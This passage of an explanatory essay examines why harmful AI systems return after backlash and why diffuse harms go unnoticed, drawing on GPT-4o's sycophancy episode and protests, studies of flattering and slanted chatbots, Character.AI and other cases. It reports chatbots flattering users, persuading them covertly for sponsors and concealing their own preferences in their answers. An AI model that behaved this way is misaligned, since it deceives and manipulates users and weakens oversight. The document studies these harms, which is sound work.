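These returns could mean that backlash is shallow, and that an owner can take a system down while people are angry and bring it back once attention moves on. PredPol's history supports this reading, since its new name and slogan did not address the complaint that software kept directing police to the same neighbourhoods.

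The Lee Luda case supports a more hopeful reading. The chatbot's first version picked its replies from messages written by real people, while its successor generated new ones. Between the two releases, South Korea's privacy regulator fined the developer. Critics who wanted a chatbot that did not repeat private messages had reason to prefer the new version to a permanent ban. Users of Google's Gemini likewise had little to gain from permanently losing the ability to generate images of people because it had once depicted Nazi-era soldiers inaccurately.

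The outcome in São Paulo is harder to judge. The metro's operator said its new system complied with the law, but passengers had no simple way to check. The new system might be an improvement if critics mainly wanted proper safeguards for biometric data, but they lost if they did not want a public transport company to scan faces.

The hopeful reading of a system's return is most plausible when critics objected to a fault and outsiders can check whether the owner has fixed it. Anyone could test Luda or Gemini again. People affected by face recognition and crime forecasting usually can't run the software, and many critics of these systems object to their purpose as well as their mistakes. The return of such a system deserves more suspicion, even if the owner says it has improved.

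Google Earth's image button could be difficult to fix in a way that satisfies its critics. A visible label would help people who see the original picture, but someone could crop it out before sharing the picture. Meta has an easier option, because it could bring back its Instagram feature only for people who opt in, the condition the actors' union had asked for.

Critics may also not notice when a withdrawn system returns. After some cities had dropped PredPol, public-records requests revealed that the company still had contracts with dozens of others, many of which had never disclosed the contracts. Residents who did not know their police had bought the software could hardly object to its continued use.

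## When users want the system that may harm them

Some withdrawn systems come back because their users demand them. In August 2025, OpenAI removed the model GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it within days after users protested losing a model they found warm. Users had also complained in April, when the company rolled back an update to the same model because it was too sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests.

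Backlash measures dissatisfaction, but people can be happy with a system that harms them and angry when they lose it.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon reported that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday and started restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT stayed online throughout, so this was a repair rather than a withdrawal, but OpenAI acted about as quickly as companies did in the fastest chatbot withdrawals.

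OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the cause. During part of a chatbot's training, the model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

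Suppose, with invented scores, that an honest answer gets 8 points from the main signal and 5 from users' ratings, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer wins 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins 7.2 to 6.8. Giving more weight to what users like can therefore make a model flatter them, even if nobody decided that it should.

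Users' approval also helped the update pass OpenAI's review. The small number of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company trusted the users' reaction over the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The trial and the outcry are compatible, because a few unhappy users are enough to start a backlash. Praise for an obviously bad plan is also easy to ridicule in public. Milder flattery might have pleased the same users without giving anyone a striking example to share.

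### The protest against GPT-4o's removal

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people posted petitions and complaints within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reported that OpenAI reversed course within 24 hours. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was restored "within days". The accounts probably differ because OpenAI announced the reversal before it restored the model. Only paying subscribers got GPT-4o back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

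Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One person wrote that it had "saved me from anxiety and depression". Others mourned it as a dead friend or complained that GPT-5 was less creative.

Some of the anger was about how OpenAI had removed the model. Users' rights came up in 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice, compared with 14.9% of other posts, but grief and betrayal were not significantly more common in those posts. Advance notice might therefore have prevented part of the protest, even among people who preferred the old model.

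The posts came from only 381 accounts, about four posts each, so they don't show how many users wanted GPT-4o back. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined a far larger collection, in which the researchers could classify about 57,000 posts. About 30% of these concerned people's experiences with the model or their trust in OpenAI, and 10% concerned users' rights and the governance of AI. The movement was large for a software complaint, but the number of posts doesn't show how many people took part.

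OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and newer models offered more warmth and more control over tone. If the 0.1% refers to all users, it understates the model's popularity, because most users did not pay and so could not choose it. That 0.1% could also be hundreds of thousands of people, since ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users in April 2025.

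People protested again. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that they described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and its successors as "cold" and "soulless". This time OpenAI did not restore the model to ChatGPT, though software developers could still use it, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The August protest had kept the model available for another six months and influenced the design of its successors, which made the second removal easier for OpenAI to defend.

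*Empathy Is Not What Changed* also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment a safety problem. Users' distress shows that GPT-4o mattered to them, but people would also protest at losing a good therapist or a useful tool, so the protests alone can't establish whether the attachment was harmful.

### What flattery does to people who like it

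*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments that gave some people a flattering chatbot and similar people a different one. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment when they published the work in *Science* under the same title, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

The researchers first measured how often 11 AI models took the user's side, using 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The version of GPT-4o they tested dated from November 2024, five months before the update that caused the outcry. So the April backlash was about an extreme form of a tendency many models shared.

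The researchers also tried statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Among replies that clearly approved or disapproved, 47% approved. But most replies did neither, so the share of all replies that explicitly approved was probably closer to one in ten.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four disputes from the forum, then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, participants discussed a real dispute of their own over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table compares people who got approval with those who got criticism.

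| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply presented as from a human or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Their own dispute, in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, but still clear. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had seen criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had seen approval.

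Participants nevertheless rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the flattering AI more, and were more willing to use it again. In the earlier version of the study, Cheng and colleagues found that people described the flattering AI as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Someone who mistakes flattery for an impartial opinion has no reason to complain about it.

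These experiments did not include a neutral reply, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. In the live chats, the critical chatbot also disapproved of participants regardless of what they had done. Nobody had established who was right, so some of the people who refused to apologise may have had good reason.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In a test with 1,099 people, one flattering conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. This weakens the case that ordinary flattery quickly worsens disputes, but it does not refute Cheng and colleagues, who asked about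 people's own conduct and whether they would apologise.

Ibrahim and colleagues also studied 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Participants either had 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. Those with the flattering one felt more understood by it and better after each conversation than those with the neutral one. But they rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent as much time with other people, and their emotional well-being was no different. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned this measure as exploratory, so another study should check the result before anyone relies on it.

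In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the flattering one, well above the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found a similar pattern in everyday tasks. Users rated the most flattering chatbot 4.47 out of 5 for respect on average, compared with 3.66 for an objective one. Discussions with the flattering chatbot were not longer, at 3.28 exchanges compared with 3.57 for the objective one. A company choosing between these two chatbots would have had a reason to prefer the flattering one if it went by ratings, but not if it counted messages.

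### Character.AI's ban on minors

Families have alleged serious harms in court. Character.AI, an American company, lets people talk with chatbot "characters" that imitate celebrities, cartoon figures or therapists. A 2024 lawsuit alleged that its chatbots drew a child into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) described a growing number of similar lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI.

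Kentucky has also sued the company, alleging that its characters encouraged users to starve and injure themselves (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). Oberoi could not reproduce this behaviour, but the conversations behind the claim dated from 2025 and the company had since added safeguards.

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, mentions at least two studies suggesting that companion chatbots may ease loneliness, though it considers the evidence shaky. Ibrahim and colleagues cite surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, but this may be because unhappy people are more likely to seek out a chatbot. Experiments that find no average effect on well-being don't rule out harm either, because a chatbot could help some people and badly harm a few others.

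On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chats by 25 November and that their daily use would be limited until then. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the company said it was responding to news reports, regulators, safety experts and parents, and the change would affect about 10% of its 20 million users. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) linked the decision to the lawsuits. On 28 October, two US senators had also announced a bill to keep minors away from AI companions.

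Many users were furious when Character.AI banned minors from its chats. Dupré, in *Character.AI Users in Full Meltdown After Minors Banned From Chats*, found minors blaming the developers, parents and other teenagers, while adults objected to uploading identity documents to prove their age. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes a user revolt against advertisements, usage limits and "frustrating guardrails". A company that simply followed its users' complaints would have loosened its safety measures.

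But some of the minors Dupré quotes supported the ban. One called the app "a drug" and was glad to lose it after trying and failing to quit. Another reported spending 13 hours a day on it and thought it had stunted their social skills, but felt it "kinda keeps me alive".

That second teenager shows why withdrawing a system can itself be dangerous. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reported that a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, feared the ban could put attached teenagers at risk of self-harm and had asked the state to issue a public warning. That danger would be a stronger reason to remove access gradually and offer support than to keep the chats open, since new users would keep forming the same attachments.

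Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Forty attorneys general then warned that its limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them. Parents and lawmakers might have to start again with a new owner, who would take over a product that many teenagers wanted back.

### New Zealand's surgery waiting lists

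In New Zealand, an outcry stopped an algorithm meant to reduce inequity in surgical waiting lists. Doctors in Auckland had found during the pandemic that Māori and Pacific patients were over-represented among people waiting for surgery. Hospitals there began using an "equity adjustor", which scored patients waiting for non-urgent operations by clinical priority, how long they had waited, where they lived, how deprived their area was, and ethnicity.

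The hospital contacted patients in order of their scores. Health New Zealand's *Evaluation of two tools used for waitlist prioritisation for planned care* (2024) explains that clinicians set each patient's clinical priority before the tool calculated a score, and that staff could override the resulting order.

In June 2023, news reports, including one in the NZ Herald, said several surgeons were upset that ethnicity affected patients' order on the list. Two opposition parties, National and ACT, promised to remove the tool. Prime Minister Chris Hipkins halted its expansion and ordered a review. The critics' simple argument was that two otherwise alike patients could have different places on the list because of their ethnicity.

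The Royal Australasian College of Surgeons' *College of Surgeons supports adding an equity lens to patient prioritisation* defended the tool as a way to correct existing bias and denied that it was "a zero-sum game". This is hard to accept, because a hospital with a fixed number of operating slots can't move one patient up the list without moving others down. A stronger argument is that the old way of ordering patients was already unfair. In the college's *Equity adjustor tool a step in the right direction*, Maxine Ronald, a surgeon in its Māori advisory group, cited research on breast cancer. Survival among non-Māori women varied with deprivation, but Māori women had the same outcomes whether rich or poor. If surgery follows a similar pattern, adjusting for poverty alone would miss part of the disadvantage.

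The review panel concluded that such tools were legally and ethically justifiable, but that the developers had not followed best practice. It could not tell whether the adjustor had reduced inequality, partly because hospitals had introduced it alongside other measures. It found no evidence of harm but lacked the data to rule it out. It recommended that hospitals already using the tool keep it, under conditions, until the country had a better plan.

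Health New Zealand stopped using the tool anyway, RNZ reported on 1 August 2024 in *Health NZ drops tool that factored in ethnicity for waitlists*. By then National and ACT were in government. The new health minister, Shane Reti, had criticised the tool in opposition and supported the decision.

The agency said it withdrew the tool because the tool was not robust, a reasonable ground for replacing it. But Auckland went back to its earlier way of managing the list, which the panel had not assessed because it was outside the review's scope. The new tool openly listed ethnicity among its factors, so anyone could object to it. The older system's unequal results appeared only in statistics, and no patient could tell from their own wait whether they had been treated unfairly.

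### Who can object when the user is content

A satisfied user is unlikely to start a backlash, and other people who are harmed may not know enough to start one. If a chatbot persuades someone not to apologise, the friend who never gets the apology also loses something, but can't connect the loss to the chatbot without having seen the conversation.

Both protests about GPT-4o followed an abrupt change, so people could compare the model with the one they had used the week before. A person who has only ever used a mildly flattering chatbot has nothing to compare it with.

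Relatives can sometimes notice harm that the user does not. The parents who sued Character.AI could see that something had gone badly wrong with their child and look for the cause. Others are less likely to notice when an adult lives alone, or when the harm is small, such as a slightly worse friendship. Outsiders can also be mistaken about what is good for someone else, so their alarm is a reason to investigate the system but doesn't prove that it does harm.

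Regret may be a better guide to harm than either complaints or heavy use. The teenager who wanted to quit Character.AI would have counted as a loyal customer in the company's usage figures. Owners could ask current and former users whether they wish they had used a product less. This would still miss users who are harmed without realising it.

Finding those users requires comparing how people fare with different versions of a system, as Ibrahim and colleagues did in their three-week study. Such a comparison can detect a small change that few participants would trace to a chatbot, and the results may support either the critics or the users. OpenAI was well placed to make one in April 2025, when it gave the flattering update to some users before the rest, but it checked whether they liked the model, not how they were doing in the rest of their lives.

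## Harms too small or too spread out to notice

Outside an experiment, someone slightly harmed by a chatbot will complain only after they notice that something is wrong, work out the cause and decide that objecting is worth the trouble.

### Naming, blaming and claiming

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the path from an injury to a dispute into three steps. *Naming* means realising that an experience was harmful. *Blaming* means holding a person or organisation responsible and believing that something could be done about it. *Claiming* means voicing the grievance and asking that person or organisation for a remedy. A dispute begins if they refuse, stall or offer less than was asked.

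Their example is asbestosis, a lung disease. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation used to take for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. They could seek compensation only once they saw their breathing as a problem and held their employer or the manufacturer responsible.

Only a small fraction of injuries become disputes, and Felstiner and colleagues wrote that most drop out in the early stages. Counts of lawsuits therefore miss most injuries, much as incident databases miss most bad chatbot conversations. Felstiner and colleagues also suspected that social position affects who gets through those stages. If so, cheaper courts and free lawyers mainly help people who already know they have a grievance, and the same is true of a complaints form for an AI system.

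Harms can go unchallenged for different reasons. Someone whose opinion shifts slightly because of a writing assistant will probably never see this as an injury. Someone who becomes depressed knows that something is wrong but can't easily blame an app, because depression has many causes. A tenant who learns that pricing software added two dollars to the rent can blame the landlord but may not think the amount is worth a claim.

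### Why millions of people may not claim

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often fail to act even when every member would gain. If a campaign wins a refund for all customers, those who did nothing get it too, so each customer has a reason to leave the work to others.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company overcharges 10 million subscribers by $5 a year each, and that a campaign to stop it would cost $200,000. Together the subscribers lose $50 million a year, 250 times the cost of the campaign. But a subscriber who spends a week organising it gets back $5 a year, the same as everyone else. The company stands to lose the whole $50 million, so it can easily justify hiring lawyers.

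Olson expected small groups to act together more readily than large ones, because one member may gain enough to justify paying for everybody. Large groups usually need compulsion or a benefit that only contributors receive. Houston's teachers, for example, could challenge their ratings through a union they already paid dues to. A class action can also give a law firm a reason to sue, since its share of the winnings may be far more than any one client stands to gain. But the firm still has to find clients who can show that the defendant harmed them.

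Olson's argument predicts less protest than occurs. About 53,000 people signed the British petition against live face recognition, although few of them could expect to gain much personally. Signing a petition takes a minute, and people also act out of anger or a sense of duty. A campaign can therefore still draw support when each person has little at stake, provided that people know about the harm and care about it.

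### How 100,000 extra cases can go unnoticed

A hypothetical product has 100 million users. Each year, 5% of them would develop a common problem such as insomnia even without the product, which raises the rate to 5.1%. The table compares it with a second hypothetical product that causes 1,000 cases a year of a condition nothing else causes. All the figures are invented.

| | Common problem, slightly more common | Condition with no other cause |
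| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases a year without the product | 5,000,000 | 0 |
| Cases a year with the product | 5,100,000 | 1,000 |
| Extra cases | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a given case is due to the product | 1 in 51 | Certain |
| Expected cases for a doctor with 2,000 patients, all users | 102 instead of 100 | 0.02 |

The first product causes 100 times as many cases, but nobody is likely to notice them. A doctor's yearly count of a problem this common would vary by about ten through chance alone, so two extra patients would not stand out. Each patient would be right to think the problem probably had another cause.

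Only about one doctor in 50 would see a case caused by the second product, but that doctor would find it unfamiliar and could describe it to colleagues and ask what the patient had been using. A few matching reports could be enough to identify the product, though this isn't guaranteed. Only asbestos causes asbestosis, yet the shipyard workers took their symptoms for granted because they expected everyone in the job to develop them.

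Researchers could detect the first product's effect by comparing users with similar people who don't use it. *Statistical primer* gives a standard formula for the number of people needed in each group:

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

- $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, here 0.05 and 0.051, and $\bar p$ is their average.
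- $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 if the researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when the product has no effect.
- $z_{1-\beta}$ is 0.842 if they want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size.

The numerator is about 0.753 and the denominator is 0.000001, so each group needs about 750,000 people. With groups that size, the researchers would expect 37,500 cases in one and 38,250 in the other. With 10,000 people in each group, which is large for most studies, they would expect 500 and 510 cases, and chance alone would typically shift that gap of 10 by about 30.

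Smaller effects are much harder to detect because halving the effect quadruples the number of people a study needs, according to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*. A rise from 5% to 5.05% among 100 million people would still cause 50,000 extra cases, but a study would need about three million people in each group to detect it.

A large sample isn't enough if the groups differ in other ways. If the product's users were slightly younger or lonelier than other people, that alone could easily change the rate of insomnia by a tenth of a percentage point. The comparison could then miss a real harm or suggest one that doesn't exist. Randomly choosing who gets the product avoids this problem. A company with 100 million users could run such a trial on 1.5% of them by withholding a new feature from half of that group. But it would also have to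 find out who developed insomnia, which software companies don't normally record.

Even a successful study might not help any one victim in court. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), written for American judges, explains that research on disease in populations can show that something causes harm and how many extra cases it causes. But a person suing for compensation usually has to show that it probably caused their own case. According to PBS, an exposure is more likely than not to have caused a case if it more than doubles the risk. The imaginary product multiplies the risk by 1.02. Even if it caused 4.9 million extra cases a year, raising the rate to 9.9%, each user's problem would still be slightly more likely to have another cause.

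### Can people tell when an AI system is influencing them?

Insomnia has symptoms, but a change of opinion usually feels like thinking, so people may not be able to identify any harm. In several experiments, researchers gave people an AI system with a built-in slant and then asked whether they had noticed the slant.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others had a writing assistant, based on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, that the researchers had instructed to argue for one side. Participants could not see the instructions, and they could accept or ignore the assistant's suggestions.

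In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant moved people in the opposite direction. Each shift was about 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a small effect. Posts that people had spent four to six minutes on were still noticeably more slanted, so accepting suggestions to finish quickly does not fully explain the influence on their writing.

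When the assistant argued against participants' own views, 30% disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable, compared with 10% when it argued for their views. The users whose beliefs it reinforced were therefore the least likely to notice its slant, and they would also have had the least reason to object to it. Participants were asked about their earlier views after the task, so some may have been put in the wrong group.

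This effect is far easier to detect than the hypothetical rise in insomnia. By the standard formula, detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 393 people in each group, and Jakesch and colleagues had about 500. But they also had to know the question was worth asking and include a comparison group without the assistant. A participant who left the study with a slightly better opinion of social media didn't know to ask whether the assistant had changed it, and had no comparison group to check against.

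In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, talk to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. In one task, participants divided a city's spare money among four services, discussed the plan with the chatbot and then revised it. Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans with the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

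More people spotted the slant here. Among those with a liberal or conservative chatbot, 54% said it was probably or definitely biased. The opinions and budgets of people who noticed the bias moved about as much as other people's, so noticing it did not measurably protect them. But the study was too small to rule out some protection, and people who notice bias may also differ from others in how easily they change their minds.

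A warning beforehand can help people resist persuasion by an AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The researchers had told ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the view most economists hold. On a five-point scale, it moved people by an average of 1.20 points. Among those who had first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their political party, it moved people by 0.86 points, or 28% less. Those who read the warning also wrote more and argued back more.

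That result suggests that public criticism could limit a slanted chatbot's influence. But in this experiment, the warning made people more resistant to a chatbot meant to correct their mistakes. A warning about bias makes people more suspicious of a chatbot whether or not the suspicion is warranted.

### A chatbot that sells books

An AI system's owner may also profit from influence that users don't notice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

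| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying sponsored books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
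| Chatbot told to persuade people and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Accuracy here means the share of books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, with people who noticed no promotion scored as zero. Scores were low mostly because people noticed nothing. Only 22.3% of those with the openly persuasive chatbot and 14.6% of those with the secretive one thought it had steered them. People who did notice could usually pick out the right books.

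Hiding the sales pitch made it less effective. Compared with the search page, the openly persuasive chatbot raised the share of people choosing sponsored books by 38.8 percentage points, and the secretive one raised it by 18.3. An owner that wanted to avoid complaints would have given up about half the extra sales to reduce the share of people who noticed by about a third. That would make sense if the owner feared a scandal, but not if a few complaints would do it little harm. The threat of backlash could therefore encourage an owner to make its influence weaker and harder to see, instead of removing it.

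These readers may not have suffered much. The researchers offered them a dollar in place of the book, and people whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their book about as often as the others. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points. A reader who ends up with a slightly less suitable book has lost very little. But if millions of people shop this way, publishers who don't pay could lose a lot of sales without seeing the conversations that caused the loss.

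### Slants that nobody ordered

In these experiments, the researchers wrote the instructions that produced the slant, but a model can also have leanings that its owner did not ask for. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) examined language models that leaned towards Joe Biden over Donald Trump before the 2024 American election. Neutral voters who talked with the models tended to shift their positions more when the answers leaned more strongly. This correlation is weaker evidence than an experiment that assigns people to different slants. Many participants, including many whose views had changed, enjoyed the conversations and wanted to continue them.

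Asking the model about its leanings may not reveal them. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' own preferences affect their answers. When models had to choose activities for users, the answers users saw were more likely than the models' written reasoning to deny that those preferences had influenced the choice. The study concludes that people who read only the answers are likely to be significantly misled.

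All the experiments with people were short, and most tested strong slants. They can't show whether opinions stay changed for months, or what happens when people also hear from friends, newspapers and rival chatbots. A weaker slant would probably affect each person less, but it would also be harder to spot.

### Less anger at algorithms than at people

Anger can make people act even when they have little to gain, but they may be less angry when software causes the harm. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) had people read about discrimination in hiring, usually against women, which they blamed on an algorithm for some readers and on a human resources specialist for others.

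In the main test, with 770 people, average outrage was 61 out of 100 at the algorithm's actions and 73 at the person's, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations. Participants thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, which statistically accounted for the difference. The researchers found no significant gap in their first 240 participants and then recruited more. The result held after they corrected for testing twice.

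The same pattern appeared in five further studies, which covered discrimination by race, age and gender. The gaps ranged from 0.26 standard deviations in the largest study, which had 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population, to 0.80 in the smallest, which had 122. Small studies often exaggerate effects, so the typical gap is probably nearer the lower end.

Among 155 technology workers in Norway, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger difference between their anger at a person who discriminated and their anger at an algorithm that did. When participants read that the algorithm's programmers worked for a company known for treating women badly, they were about as outraged as when a person had discriminated.

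Protesters target the organisation rather than its software, so anger at the company matters most for a backlash, but the evidence on it is less clear. In one study, Bigman and colleagues measured outrage at the company before and after people learned about the discrimination. Beforehand, people were angrier at a company that let an algorithm screen applicants (24 out of 100, compared with 11). Afterwards, the ratings were 65 and 60, too close for the researchers to be confident of any difference. Learning of the discrimination added less anger when an algorithm was involved, but the company did not end up facing less anger overall.

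The gap returned when the question was about legal responsibility. In a study of 225 men, agreement that the company was liable for intentional discrimination averaged 49 out of 100 for the algorithm and 67 for the person. The difference is partly reasonable, since software has no hostility toward women. But the same reasoning may lead people to hold a company less responsible even when it chose the software and could have tested it.

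Other research is mixed. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported four studies in which 1,252 people attributed more sexism to an algorithm than to a person for the same act. One of the researchers behind the earlier finding took part, so the disagreement isn't just between rival groups. The results may differ because of how the story describes the algorithm, or because public opinion about AI has changed.

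*For Me or Against Me?* suggests that people on the losing side of a decision may be even more accepting than the bystanders Bigman and colleagues tested. In four studies, people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer if AI had made it than if a person had, and were more willing to accept it. An applicant who assumes that the software was impartial is unlikely to ask whether it made a mistake.

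Bigman and colleagues also told participants in their experiments that discrimination had taken place, and in several of the stories an external audit had already established it. A real applicant who is rejected normally learns only that she was rejected, not how the software rated other women.

### Can people pool their complaints?

When Felstiner and colleagues wrote, an injured person could not search the internet for others with the same problem. Posting a complaint now takes a few minutes, and joining a campaign takes so little effort that Olson's argument is weaker. One unusually determined person can also do work that benefits everyone, like the resident of Pflugerville, Texas, who requested the search records of the city's cameras.

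Sharing their stories on the #NotMyDebt website helped Robodebt recipients because each already had a letter showing who wanted money from them and how much. With that first step done, comparing letters helped them with the second.

Pooling is much less useful for the imaginary product that makes insomnia slightly more common. Suppose that 1% of users with insomnia post about it and mention the product. There will be 50,000 posts if the product is harmless and 51,000 if it causes 100,000 extra cases. The posters may all be sincere, and many will have convincing stories about sleeping badly after they began using the product. But readers can't tell from the posts whether the product causes insomnia, and an owner that dismisses the complaints as coincidence could be right. For the condition with no other cause, the same 1% would produce only ten posts, but they would be much better evidence.

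Complaints about a common problem are more informative when they share an unusual detail. For example, people might report that the problem began within days of the same update and stopped when they switched to an older version. A gradual effect that starts at a different time for each user leaves no such pattern.

AI tools may make some patterns easier to find. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) presents free software that looks for a model's opinions on disputed topics. In one method, the software debates the model without asking for its opinion, playing a user who agrees, disagrees or is neutral. Another model then judges what the tested model concedes and resists. A model that defends the same position with all three users has its own slant, while one that moves towards each user's view is sycophantic.

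A test like this doesn't depend on users noticing anything. It can also be very large, because software can repeat a question far more cheaply than researchers can recruit people. If a shopping chatbot recommended a brand in 5.1% of conversations instead of 5%, a tester might need about 750,000 conversations with each of two versions to be reasonably sure of finding the difference. That is expensive but possible, whereas most researchers couldn't follow 1.5 million people for a year.

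The tester needs access to the version that customers use, though. In the bookshop experiment, the persuasion came from instructions added to ordinary models, so testing those models without the instructions would have missed it. A chatbot that adapts to each customer's history is even harder to test from outside, because the tester has to invent the customers.

Such tests also measure what a system writes rather than its effects on readers. To find 100,000 extra cases of insomnia, an AI tool would need records of who used the product and who became ill. The product's owner has the usage records, while doctors and hospitals have the medical ones. Combining them would give somebody a list of users with their medical histories, which many users might consider worse than the harm under investigation.

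## How harms came to light without mass outcry

Hospitals already have records of what their software recommended for each patient and what happened to that patient afterwards. Researchers with access to such records exposed two of the best-documented hidden harms without any protest or viral post to prompt them. In other cases, the evidence came from journalists or from an employee who copied internal documents.

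| System | Who exposed the problem | Their access | Time in use before exposure | Result by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optum's software for choosing patients who get extra care | University and hospital researchers | Inputs, scores and health records of about 50,000 patients | At least six years | The developer confirmed the bias and tested a fix |
| Epic's sepsis model | Researchers at a hospital that used it | Scores and records from nearly 40,000 hospital stays | About three years | Epic rebuilt it, but many customers kept the old version |
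| RealPage's rent-setting software | Journalists | Company material and interviews | About 18 years | Limits on the data it may use, and about $360 million for renters |
| Instagram's ranked feed | An employee, through a newspaper | Internal research | Five years | Court verdicts against Meta, and age limits in some countries |

Typical delays are probably longer, because the table leaves out harms that are still hidden.

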